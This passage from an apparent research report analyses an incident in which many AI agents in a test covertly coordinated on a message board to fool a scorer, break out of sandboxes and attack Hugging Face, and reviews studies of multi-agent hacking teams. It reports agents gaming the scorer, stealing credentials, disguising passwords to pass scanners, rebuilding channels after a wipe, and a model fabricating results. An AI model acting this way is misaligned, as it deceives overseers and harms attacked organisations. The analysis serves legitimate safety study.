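Pheromone also fades, unlike the messages on the board. When ants find several sources of food, they tend to settle on the nearest, because the trail to a distant source evaporates between trips. Old messages stayed on the board until someone removed them, so agents had to search through abandoned requests to find live ones. But the agents had an advantage over insects in handling misleading traces. When a researcher made a hole in a wasp's nearly finished mud funnel, the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first, as if the hole were the entrance to a new nest. Agents that set off a false alarm on the board could explain the mistake, and others could take the explanation into account.

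### Shared goals and partial information

Team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s, starts with people who already want the same thing. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) presents such a team as a particularly simple form of organisation to study first. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Pratt and Zeckhauser explain that members who fully share their interests have an automatic incentive to cooperate, within the limits of communication and the resources it takes.

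Even so, a team can easily do badly if its agents follow the wrong rule. In an invented example, two agents both want to restore a missing file, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of noticing that it is gone. The file is restored only if exactly one of them uploads a copy, because two uploads would corrupt each other. If each agent uploads whenever it notices the loss, the chance of restoring the file is 32 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if only one of them is allowed to upload.

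| Rule | Chance of restoring the file |
|---|---|
| Each agent uploads if it notices | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% |
| Each agent that notices uploads with probability 0.625 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% |
| Only agent A uploads | 80% |
| A uploads if it notices, and B uploads only if A has not | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96% |

Two agents with nothing to distinguish them can't follow the rule "only A uploads", because neither knows whether it is A. At best they can act at random, which succeeds half the time. To do better, they need a difference, such as a name or an order of arrival. The last rule also requires B to know what A has done. Names, claims of ownership and holds gave the Hugging Face agents some of what they needed to follow such rules.

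Finding the best rule soon becomes impractical as a team grows. An agent that can receive ten different messages and choose between two actions has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible rules. Ten such agents have 2<sup>100</sup> combinations of rules, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Some problems have shortcuts. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Radner showed that simple linear rules are optimal when the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and the penalty rises with the square of the error. But Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Decentralised Markov decision problems are harder still. In these, the agents act repeatedly and each action changes the situation that the others face, which is closer to what happened on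 the board.

Team theory therefore predicts willing cooperation along with much wasted effort. This fits the Hugging Face agents, which shared discoveries freely but duplicated projects and overwrote one another's files. Their interests were also unusually compatible. One agent's pass did not reduce another's chance of passing, so an agent usually lost nothing by sharing a trick. The agents would have had a reason to keep discoveries to themselves if OpenAI had graded them against one another.

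But they were not a team in Radner's strict sense, because each had its own task. One agent considered waiting to post a method on the board until it had read the records it wanted, partly to "avoid swarm" and partly because the service might fix the flaw. This suggests agents saw a conflict when a discovery might stop working if too many of them used it.

Another difference is that the standard theory assumes the team has a central planner. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a centre that considers what each member is likely to learn, then specifies which messages members should send and how they should act. No agent on the board knew how many others there were or what they had seen. Team theory therefore explains the problem the agents faced better than it explains how they came up with their rules. The theory also requires common beliefs, but they do not have to be true. Most of the agents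 expected a transcript check that OpenAI had never set up, and this shared mistake probably made it easier for them to agree on a plan.

### Focal points and conventions

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not agree beforehand. Many chose Grand Central Station, and most chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that stands out to each person and that each expects to stand out to the other.

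The philosopher David Lewis built on this in *Convention* (1969) to explain how such solutions last. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each party follows because it expects the others to. There must also be an alternative that would have worked if everyone had followed it, as with driving on the left or the right.

Copies of one model should be very good at finding each other's focal points, because the same options stand out to all of them. Suppose an agent can leave a note in any of ten places. Two agents choosing at random will pick the same place 10 per cent of the time. If each has a 70 per cent chance of picking the same favourite, and is equally likely to pick any of the other nine, the chance of a match rises to

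0.7² + 9 × (0.3 ÷ 9)² = 0.50

Agents can end up in the same place without thinking about each other. The people Schelling asked were trying to meet someone, whereas most of the Hugging Face agents that turned to the package store were looking for software or a way to cheat. They went to the same place because they were similar, and discovered each other only after they got there.

Similarity hinders agents that need to make different choices. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents picked the same branch name. The chance that two randomly chosen agents shared a name was therefore at least (18 × 17) ÷ (30 × 29), or about 35 per cent. Agents in Riedl's guessing game face the same difficulty.

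Lewis's account fits what agents did after they met. Messages were scattered at first, but OpenAI estimates that the main board ended up with at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication through the store. Wijk and colleagues consider this plausible, though they did not check it carefully. Agents had found at least three other ways to communicate through the store, and a few exchanged files through outside services. An agent that wanted an answer had good reason to post where it expected others to look, even if another place would have worked as well. The board may also have been easier to use than the alternatives, so convention may explain only part of its success.

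The behaviour of the agent behind the second mailbox came particularly close to Lewis's definition. When it found that the agent it was replying to had no mailbox, it went back to posting on the main list. It preferred the new practice but followed the old one because it expected the other agent to follow it too.

Focal points do much less to explain the attack itself. If Hugging Face had been an obvious target to every copy of the research model, many agents should have turned to it soon after they started. Instead, one agent drew attention to a dataset there on the morning of July 9, and most of the others turned to the site only two days later, after the board had a working method. The theory also doesn't explain how agents divided the work once they had chosen a target.

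Even a participant can find it hard to tell salience from imitation. The agent that founded the main board thought many others had discovered messaging at the same time, but they had mostly found its message and copied the idea.

### Thresholds and cascades

Some choices depend on how many others have already made them. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the example of a riot, where each person's risk of arrest falls as more people join. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person does, because at that point the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

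The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose there are 100, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The agent with threshold 0 acts without waiting for anyone. Its action triggers the agent with threshold 1, those two trigger the agent with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have acted.

If the agent with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the agent with threshold 0 still acts, but no other agent follows because each is waiting for at least two to go first. Changing one agent's threshold by 1 therefore reduces the number of agents that act from the whole group to one.

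In general, if r(t) is the share that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share of the group with thresholds of x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when r = F(r), which means that everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined.

Small differences can matter in less contrived groups too. Granovetter considers a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. As the spread of thresholds widens, the final number of rioters climbs slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reaches about 12.2. Chance differences in who joins a crowd can also change the outcome. If crowds of 100 are drawn at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, about half will produce no rioters or only one.

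If copies of a model all had exactly the same threshold, there could be no cascade. They would all act at once if the threshold were zero, and none would start if it were higher. A cascade among copies therefore requires some differences in their circumstances, such as their tasks, their remaining budgets or what they have read. The Hugging Face agents differed in all of these, and a model's output also varies somewhat at random.

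The agents that rushed to join on July 11 may have been reacting to the news of a working method rather than to one another, although the rush looks like a cascade. Similarly, people who open their umbrellas at the same time are usually reacting to the rain. Granovetter takes this example from the sociologist Max Weber, and adds that a threshold model is of little interest when most thresholds are 0 or 100 per cent, because hardly anyone's choice then depends on what others do.

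The timing is consistent with both a cascade and a response to news. The method first worked at about 04:40, participation began to climb steeply at about 06:00, and the most agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00. A cascade would build up gradually like this, but so would a response to news if agents were busy with long commands and read the board at different times.

The size of the response makes a delicate chain of thresholds a less likely explanation. In Granovetter's simulations, people give extra weight to what their friends do. This usually breaks the chain in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, and the most common result is a single rioter. The agents on the board also paid more attention to some peers than to others, and they often missed messages. More than 90 per cent still joined, so many of them probably had low thresholds or were responding mainly to the news.

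Events after July 12, when much of the group stopped running, also count against a pure cascade. Granovetter describes a "reverse bandwagon", in which some people leave a riot and others stop because the crowd has shrunk. Activity did fall, but the investigators attribute this to the ended runs and to a lack of useful results about the scorer. Some of the remaining agents went further into Hugging Face's systems than before, so their willingness to continue evidently didn't depend on hundreds of others taking part.

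Repeating the test many times with the same model would be the clearest way to distinguish the explanations. If a cascade is near its tipping point, almost every agent should join in some runs and almost none in others. If the agents are responding to news, roughly the same share of them should join each time. If cascades do occur, one test in which few agents attack is weak evidence that a model is safe, and one mass attack is equally weak evidence that nearly every copy was inclined to attack. Granovetter also discusses interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think their crimes were right but joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. The agents had no such status to lose, but they also often took part in something they recognised as wrong.

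### Volunteering for the group

The economist Mancur Olson examined a different obstacle in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to provide it, so a self-interested member is tempted to leave the work to others, especially in a large group, where one contribution makes little difference. Olson concluded that large groups will usually fail to provide such goods unless they can compel members to contribute or reward those who do.

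A trick that fools the scorer on every task is a public good for agents with impossible tasks. Olson's theory predicts that most of them would read the board and contribute nothing, but the investigators did not observe this. Posting a trick takes very little effort once an agent has found it, which explains part of the difference but not why agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs.

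A simple calculation shows when an agent would volunteer. Let q be its own chance of passing, which it gives up by running the experiment. Let n be the number of peers that would benefit and d the increase in each peer's chance of passing. Finally, let w be how much the agent cares about a peer's success compared with its own, so that w = 0 is complete selfishness and w = 1 is complete impartiality. The agent volunteers if

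w × n × d > q

Suppose, using numbers chosen for illustration and not taken from the incident, that there are 500 peers (n = 500) and an experiment raises each one's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point (d = 0.001). The experiment then produces half an extra pass on average. If the agent has only a 2 per cent chance of passing, it will volunteer as long as w is above 0.04, which means valuing a peer's success more than a twenty-fifth as much as its own. If it has a 50 per cent chance, w must exceed 1, so it would have to value a peer's success more than its own.

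This helps explain why the recruiters' arguments worked. One recruiter lowered a volunteer's estimate of q by telling it that it had no score to lose, and raised its estimate of n × d by telling it that the result would save hundreds. The volunteer then reasoned that sacrifice was rational in terms of the "expected aggregate", which suggests that it was adding up the effects on everyone.

The calculation also fits the agent that deleted its reporting script. The script might not have ended the agent's chances of passing, so the expected loss was the risk of failure multiplied by q. The agent was over 90 per cent confident of passing and thought the risk might be more than 20 per cent, which gives an expected loss of about 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. With the illustrative benefit above, w would have had to exceed 0.36. The agent also thought the group already had enough evidence, so its estimate of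 d was probably low.

However, almost any decision fits the formula if researchers can choose w after seeing the decision. To test the formula, they would have to estimate w from some of an agent's choices and then use that estimate to predict others. The formula also doesn't explain where w comes from.

Group size has two opposite effects on volunteering. A larger group makes volunteering more worthwhile for an agent that cares at all about its peers, because they can copy a discovery without using it up. But somebody else is also more likely to run the experiment. If each of 500 others has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that none of them will is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7 per cent. The agent's own contribution then makes so little difference that, even with q = 0.02, the agent would have to value a peer about six times as much as itself for volunteering to be worthwhile.

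General appeals should therefore work poorly in a large group. A request to one named agent should work better, because that agent has less reason to expect someone else to act. The evidence from the board is mixed. Recruiters did approach particular agents, but several agents tried the first proposal for scripts that reported on the scorer, though nobody had asked them individually. They may not have known how many others were about to do the same.

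Copies of one model might also have a reason to cooperate that Olson did not consider. In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that people who know they reason alike should choose whatever would be best if they all chose it. He called this superrationality. In the illustration above, the group gains whenever n × d is greater than q, so a superrational agent would volunteer as if w were 1, even if it cared only about its own task.

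One copy's decision does not cause the others to make the same one, and philosophers disagree about whether a correlation between their choices is still a reason to act. An agent could also benefit from its peers' sacrifices while refusing to make any itself. Agents with different tasks and budgets may not reason alike anyway. The volunteers described earlier mentioned helping their peers, fairness and obeying the group, but did not mention expecting their copies to choose as they did. A general habit of helping seems a simpler explanation.

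### Conditions that favour undesigned coordination

Taken together, the theories suggest that agents are more likely to coordinate without being designed to when five conditions hold:

- They have a channel, which can be anything that one agent can change and another can observe. Agents can meet at a focal point without one, but they cannot pass on a discovery or see how many others have joined.
- They face a common obstacle, so that removing it for one helps the others. This gives agents with separate tasks something close to a team's shared goal.
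- They are similar enough to look in the same places and understand one another's messages. Some differences in their circumstances also help, because otherwise they will duplicate work and may all wait for someone else to start.
- Sharing is cheap compared with what the others gain from it.
- They have time to find one another's traces, develop conventions and make use of what they learn.

The Hugging Face agents had all five, which makes it hard to tell how much each one mattered. The evidence is strongest for the common obstacle. Agents with solvable tasks ran on the same models and could reach the same store, but they appear to have made little use of the board. The obstacle may not have to be an impossible task, since the agents on the German wiki were mainly short of time. Not all five are always necessary. In the naming game, agents agreed on a letter simply because the experimenters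 rewarded them for matching.

Each theory would be in trouble if experiments produced the wrong results:

| Theory | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Stigmergy | Agents build on one another's work just as well when they cannot see any traces of it |
| Team theory | Agents with a shared goal withhold useful discoveries even when sharing costs them nothing |
| Focal points and conventions | Copies of one model make matching choices no more often than different models do, or keep to a practice after learning that the others have dropped it |
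| Thresholds | Agents with the same information join equally often whether they believe that two others or 200 have joined |
| Public goods, with some concern for peers | Agents with a good chance of passing volunteer as readily as agents with almost none |

The theories are partly compatible. Agents could meet at a focal point, share notes as a team and then join an attack in a cascade, so evidence against one theory would not necessarily support another.

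Thresholds may be the hardest to measure. One can estimate an agent's threshold by counting how many had joined before it did, but Granovetter warns that using this to explain the order of joining would be circular. A better test is to predict behaviour in a group that was not used to make the estimates. Granovetter describes how David Dozier tried this with records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier related women's thresholds to their characteristics in 18 of the villages and used the results to predict adoption in the other five. When those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than ordinary statistical methods. Above that level it did far better, although some of the characteristics may have been consequences of adoption. OpenAI could similarly estimate thresholds from one set of ExploitGym runs and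 predict how many agents would join in another.

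## How much does teamwork add to an AI attack?

In theory, agents that share their discoveries can turn an attack that would almost certainly fail into one that will probably succeed. The gain in practice is much harder to estimate, because experiments that compare teams of attacking agents with single agents have tended to give the team more computing power, more memory or better tools as well. No one has tested whether a single agent could have done what the group did in the Hugging Face incident.

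### More attempts, shared discoveries and specialists

A hundred agents can make a hundred attempts in the time one agent takes to make one, which helps even if they never communicate. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) had a model try to fix real software bugs. It fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt per bug, and produced at least one correct fix for 56 per cent with 250 attempts per bug.

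Some bugs were evidently beyond the model however often it tried, since 250 independent attempts, each with a 15.9 per cent chance of fixing any given bug, would have fixed practically all of them. Copies of one model in an attack will share such limits. Extra attempts are also useful only if someone can recognise the one that worked. This is often easy for an attacker, who can test a stolen password by trying to log in with it.

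Shared discoveries matter most when a task has several stages, because an agent can start from the furthest point that any other agent has reached. OpenAI describes a separate test in which an agent took a Hugging Face credential from the message board and used it to obtain credentials for cloud storage. It then reported on the board that the new credentials worked, so other agents did not need to find them.

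Specialisation is a less obvious advantage for copies of one model, because they start with the same abilities. But an agent that works on one kind of problem can still have tools and instructions suited to that problem, and it can fill its limited working memory with relevant material. During a long run, it may also learn things that would take a new agent hours to learn.

### A worked example

Suppose an attack has three stages. There are 100 agents, and each gets one try per stage with a 2 per cent chance of success. An isolated agent has to succeed three times in a row, which has a probability of 0.02<sup>3</sup>, or 8 in a million. The chance that at least one of the 100 completes the attack is

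1 − (1 − 0.000008)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.08%

Now suppose that as soon as one agent completes a stage, all the others can start from there. The group needs only one success per stage:

1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 86.7% for each stage, and 0.867<sup>3</sup> ≈ 65% for all three

Sharing makes success about 800 times as likely, although no agent has become any better at hacking.

Similarity between agents can remove most of this gain. If the 100 agents fall into ten groups whose members all try exactly the same thing, they do no better than ten independent agents. The chance of completing a stage drops to 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 18.3 per cent, and the chance of completing all three drops to about 0.6 per cent.

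These figures rest on generous assumptions. Every try has the same chance of success, and agents fail independently of one another, apart from the copying within groups. Agents recognise a success immediately, pass it on with no overhead, and can all use it. No defender notices the failed tries or closes off a stage once an agent has completed it.

The assumption that discoveries reach everyone did not always hold for the Hugging Face agents. Wijk and colleagues found at least three agents that seem to have had a working version of one technique before another agent's version spread widely on the board. One stopped running about 22 seconds after it succeeded. The other two apparently never posted ready-to-use code with instructions, unlike the agent whose version spread. The investigators had to estimate the times, so they are unsure of the order of events. Regardless of the order, a discovery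 adds little to the group's chances if other agents can't find it or make it work.

The example also shows why isolated agents are a poor comparison for a team. A single agent that can try each stage up to 100 times and keep its progress has a 65 per cent chance of completing the attack, the same as the group. If it can divide the same 300 tries among the stages as it likes, its chance rises to 94 per cent, because it doesn't have to give up after 100 failures at one stage. The large gain therefore comes from keeping progress, which doesn't require a group. In this example, the group adds speed, because it can make 100 tries at once.

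A real agent may do worse than this if it keeps returning to its own bad ideas. A group of copies may have the same problem, because copies that act alike can repeat the same bad ideas.

### What the costs do to the result

Agents have to spend time reading messages, may repeat one another's work, and can pass on mistakes. All three happened on the Hugging Face message board. The same example, in which all the numbers are invented, gives a rough idea of how much each problem might matter.

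| Situation | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 100 isolated agents | 0.08% |
| 100 agents that share each success | 65% |
| Sharing, but reading messages uses up half the tries | 26% |
| Sharing, but each of the two handovers has a 20% chance of being ruined by a false report | 42% |
| Sharing, but each agent works on only one stage | 12% |
| Sharing, but the agents are worth only ten independent ones | 0.6% |

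The calculation for false reports assumes that the group never recovers from one, though groups often can. Isolated agents still have an advantage here, because a mistake by one agent ruins only its own attempt.

The result for specialists assumes that 33 agents work on each stage and are no better at it than any other agent. They would need about a 6 per cent chance of success per try, three times the original figure, to bring the group back to 65 per cent. But they would make only a third as many tries, so specialisation could still be worthwhile for an attacker who pays for each try.

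Duplication does by far the most damage in the table. But how similar real agents are has to be measured, and it probably changes during an attack. Copies that start with the same ideas may become more varied as they read different messages and get stuck in different places, or they may become less varied if they all adopt the same plan.

### CAESAR's hacking challenges

In *When LLMs Team Up*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a team of agents called CAESAR on 25 puzzles from a 2021 hacking competition. The puzzles fall into five categories, such as attacking a website or breaking a code, and the aim of most is to find a hidden string.

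This is designed coordination, since people fixed all the roles in advance. One agent gathers evidence, another suggests possible attacks and a third chooses a plan. Specialists carry out the plan, and a validator checks the results. Only findings that pass go into a store of knowledge the team can use later.

Qi and colleagues ran each puzzle five times with a team and five times with a single agent, using four different models. That makes 125 runs per model in each condition. Adding up their published success rates gives these totals:

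| Model | Successful team runs out of 125 | Successful single-agent runs out of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56 | 12 |
| Grok-4 | 44 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 37 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 1 |

Overall, the teams succeeded in 31 per cent of runs and the single agents in 5 per cent. The teams did better with every model and in every category.

Qi and colleagues think this shows that coordination contributes more to an attack than the model's raw ability, but their results don't support this very clearly. The GPT-5 team succeeded about three times as often as the DeepSeek-R1 team with the same roles, and the DeepSeek-R1 team did only slightly better than GPT-5 alone. An attacker using DeepSeek-R1 alone would therefore have gained roughly as much from switching to GPT-5 as from building a team.

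### Were the budgets equal?

Qi and colleagues matched only the tools and the one-hour time limit between the team and the single agent. They describe the budgets as matched but don't report how many tokens each side used. The team's members wrote and read reports in every round, so the team probably used many more tokens, and some of its advantage may have come from the extra computing rather than from teamwork.

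The single agent was also slow for a reason unrelated to teamwork. A person ran the commands it wrote and gave it the results, whereas the team ran its commands automatically. Qi and colleagues explain that most current models cannot run arbitrary commands on their own, but the team used the same models.

This could easily have affected the results. In one example, the team's log contains 934 commands. To match that in an hour, a person would have to run one about every four seconds. The time limit is also puzzling, because the single agent averaged up to 86 minutes on some puzzles.

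The biggest difference may have been that the team kept its store of knowledge from one run to the next. Qi and colleagues describe no such store for the single agent. In its first run, the GPT-5 team solved almost none of the reverse-engineering puzzles, which require working out how a program functions. In its fifth, when it could use what it had learned in the first four, it solved about 80 per cent.

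First runs give a fairer comparison, because the team has had little chance to build up knowledge. Approximate figures are available for three of the categories:

| Category | GPT-5 team, first run | GPT-5 alone, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | About 40% | 28% |
| Memory corruption | About 20% | 8% |
| Reverse engineering | Near 0% | 0% |

The team is still ahead, but these categories have only 15 puzzles, and the gap is about one puzzle. Much of the team's later advantage may have come from remembering earlier attempts, which a single agent could also do if it had a place to keep notes.

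The paper also contains mistakes that make its exact figures hard to trust. For one puzzle, the Grok-4 team's success rate is 100 per cent in the text but 60 per cent in the tables. The direction of the result seems believable, but the sixfold difference in success rates is probably a poor estimate of how much teamwork contributed.

### More secrets, but caught more often

Qi and colleagues also tested the same roles in social engineering. The target was an AI agent playing an executive who had three secrets and instructions not to reveal them. A team and a single agent each talked to a separate copy of this executive for ten rounds.

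The team obtained 14 of a possible 30 secrets, and the single agent obtained 7. The target recognised the team's attempt in six rounds and the single agent's in only two, so Qi and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that the team ran a lower risk of detection.

Even so, the team got nine secrets in rounds where it escaped detection, compared with three for the single agent. Whether this makes the team the better attacker depends on what happens after detection. The target caught the team in each of the first four rounds, and a real executive might not have agreed to a fifth. The experiment had only ten rounds and an artificial target, so it can't show how persuasive such a team would be against people, but it suggests that teamwork can help an attack gain more while making it easier to detect.

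### An earlier team of specialists

People have designed teams of hacking agents since at least 2024. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Richard Fang and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 agents could exploit flaws in web software without being told what the flaws were. A planning agent explored each site and launched other agents that specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

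In the first version of the study, the team of AI agents exploited 53 per cent of 15 real vulnerabilities when it had five attempts at each. Fang and colleagues reported that the team did up to 4.5 times as well as a single agent when neither had a description of the flaw.

This gain is plausible because a lone agent tended to commit to one type of attack and then struggled to try another. A planner that can start a fresh specialist avoids this problem. But the specialists also had documents about their own kind of flaw, and the planner could launch several of them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of teamwork. GPT-4 is also a very old model, and newer models are so much better at long tasks that a single one might not need a planner to switch attacks.

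### When several agents do better or worse than one

Studies outside hacking have controlled the budget more carefully. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, using the same tools and token budgets. How the teams compared with single agents depended mostly on the task.

Teams with a central coordinator scored about 81 per cent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which agents can split into parts and work on at the same time. Every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent on a planning task where each step depended on the one before. When several agents share a fixed budget, each has less for its own reasoning and uses some of its share on messages.

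Kim and colleagues also found that errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked independently without any check on their results, but only about fourfold with a central coordinator. Adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. That threshold comes from only four sets of tasks, so it may not apply to hacking. If it does, teams should help most with attacks that a single agent usually fails at. CAESAR's single agents scored well below the threshold.

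An intrusion includes both kinds of work. Agents can easily divide a search for exposed passwords, since one agent's search doesn't depend on another's. Working out how to exploit a single flaw is more like the planning task, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. Adding agents throughout an attack could therefore speed up some stages and slow down others.

Teams look much better when the budget is not fixed. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent with several subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single agent on the company's own research test. But Anthropic says its multi-agent systems typically use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many. On a separate web-browsing test, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the differences in performance by itself.

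Both comparisons are useful, but for different purposes. Comparing on a fixed budget shows whether organising agents as a team is efficient. An attacker with plenty of money or stolen computing may not care about efficiency, and a team can be a practical way for them to use more computing than one agent could in the time available.

### A campaign directed by people

In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign in which hackers used several copies of its model Claude together. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

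The group's operators built a system that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to agents running Claude. They chose the targets and persuaded the model that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the practical work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Because the operators designed the coordination, the case shows what people can do with a team of agents, but it isn't evidence that agents would form such a team by themselves.

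The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is also weak evidence of how much the agents gained from working together, because it compares the AI's share of the work with the people's. It would be the same if one agent had done all the AI's work in sequence, more slowly.

Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up results, such as passwords that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its claims. In an unsupervised group, other agents might have built on the false ones.

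Outside researchers doubted how important the campaign was. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Ars Technica reported that some of them compared Claude to hacking tools that have automated parts of attacks for decades, and pointed to the small number of successful break-ins. Critics also complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces other companies would need to look for the same attackers or check the account. Anthropic corrected an early claim that the agents made thousands of requests per second to say that they made thousands in total, often several per second.

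These doubts mostly concern how independent and effective the AI was. Anthropic could see how the hackers used its model, so it had good evidence that the campaign happened. It could see less of what happened inside the targets' networks, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its models are capable and that it can catch people who misuse them.

### Could one long-running agent have done the same?

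Wijk and colleagues conclude that the Hugging Face agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Their examples include learning how the scorer started, building easier versions of many target programs, and maintaining shared tools for internet access. They made no controlled comparison, and they acknowledge that the difficulty of some milestones is hard to judge without further experiments.

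The judgement is most convincing for the experiments on the scorer. A lone agent would have stopped running before its script could report back, no matter how capable it was or how much computing power it had. The same problem arises with experiments that might end a run, since the agent might stop before it can use the result. Teamwork doesn't have this advantage in the worked example, where a failed attempt has no consequences for the agent.

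The case that teamwork helps is weaker for breaking into other systems. OpenAI reports that on July 9 two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, so at least that step did not need a group. In the attack on Hugging Face, a single agent made two of the main breakthroughs, finding the exposed credentials and designing the malicious dataset.

That agent did have help. It was searching for credentials because others on the board wanted them, and it might never have considered Hugging Face on its own. The group may therefore have contributed partly by directing capable agents towards a promising target, which is hard to measure by asking who made each discovery.

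There is some evidence that a few shared discoveries mattered much more than the constant exchange of messages. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to score each message by how much it changed the behaviour of the agents that read it. Influence was highly concentrated in a few messages, and the most important was a bundle of code for storing replacement target programs. The scores exaggerate this pattern somewhat because the investigators squared them, so a message rated 5 counts 25 times as much as one rated 1.

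It is also unclear how much of the group's work was useful, including the milestones that a lone agent could not have reached. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and the investigators admit that coordination may sometimes have distracted the agents from that goal. Even the most influential post was part of a plan that may have been unworkable, because the targets might never have been loaded from the place where agents stored the replacements.

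For an organisation under attack, the difference in speed may matter more than whether one agent could eventually have done the same. Agents took less than 13 hours to go from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access to a cluster of the company's machines. If all of the roughly 700 attackers had been active throughout, they would have done about 9,100 hours of work, more than a year for one agent working without a break. This is an upper limit, since many of them were active for only part of that time and much of their work was wasted. But even if only a tenth of that work was useful, a lone agent would have needed about five weeks to do it, and Hugging Face shut the attackers out within three days.

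## How do groups of attacking agents respond when defenders act?

The Hugging Face agents usually found a way past a single obstacle, sometimes within hours. They lost their access to Hugging Face only after the company closed several routes, and they stopped altogether only when OpenAI ended their runs. But not every disruption came from a defender, and when defenders did cause one, some agents did not realise anyone was acting against them.

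### The wiped message board

When OpenAI replaced its package store on July 6, the agents lost all their messages, their shared login and their way of becoming administrators. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed. According to OpenAI, an agent succeeded at 00:06 UTC on July 8, and by 17:00 that day agents were exchanging messages again.

The agents worked faster than these dates suggest, because OpenAI had paused many of its tests. The earliest new transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received begin at about 21:00 on July 7. From that point, agents took about three hours to reach the internet and 20 hours to set up a new channel. The original board took about three weeks to appear, from the first file agents left in the store on April 20 to the first message on May 12.

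The agents may have learned how to rebuild, but other explanations are possible. In July OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once, many of them on impossible tasks, so some were likely to find any opening by chance. The research model had also trained while agents were using an earlier board. We can't tell from the two rebuilding times alone which of these mattered more.

The wipe is also a poor test of what happens when a defender tries to stop agents communicating, because OpenAI was repairing a break-in and the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet grasped the significance of the messages. SC Media (2026) makes this sound like a deliberate move against the group. Its report on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference says that OpenAI cut off the agents' access to the board and the agents soon set up another.

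The repair kept the agents from regaining administrator access for about five and a half days of running time. Their attempts failed until 08:46 on July 13, when they succeeded through a different, previously unknown flaw. That delay would have given OpenAI plenty of time to end the test if it had noticed the new board.

### Retrying, switching route, warning and stopping

Individual agents responded to obstacles in four main ways, often combining them.

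Many agents simply tried again. One found that Hugging Face was blocking every intermediary server it had used to hide where its requests came from. It concluded that the company's detection was very broad and decided to try a less conspicuous kind of server. This was barely an adaptation, since the rest of its plan stayed the same.

Others switched to a different route when they were blocked. On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls refused the connection, as intended, but the agent then got out through the package store.

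Agents also warned their peers. On the evening of July 9, several agents that had volunteered to run the same risky experiment stopped posting, and another agent told everyone to stop trying it. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators did not confirm that the experiment was the cause, but the agent that gave the warning had good reason to suspect it.

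A warning can save a group a lot of work. Suppose 200 agents would each spend half an hour discovering that a stolen password no longer works, wasting 100 hours in total. If a warning reaches 80 per cent of them in time, they waste only 20 hours. Agents can also learn from the warning which routes are still worth trying, so a defender who closes one route may unintentionally help the group concentrate on the others.

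Stopping was the rarest response, and usually applied only to one line of work. After Hugging Face revoked credentials on July 13, one agent confirmed that its token was invalid and considered whether to tell the others. It then posted a warning that the token was conclusively invalid and added "laneDead", meaning that this part of the operation was over.

Other agents misunderstood the same lockout. One received an error that usually means a service is temporarily unavailable. It guessed that too much activity had overwhelmed the service and decided to wait for the service to recover. Another found that its token had expired and considered making a new one, but realised it lacked the access and also decided to wait. An agent that mistakes a lockout for an outage loses time, but it is likely to try again.

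In the examples Wijk and colleagues saw, agents usually worked around a security check only when it blocked their next step. For instance, after an automatic scanner rejected a file containing a password, an agent planned to disguise the password. Agents rarely reasoned about the people behind such checks or how they might respond. They seem to have treated defences as technical faults to get round, rather than as signs that an opponent had noticed them.

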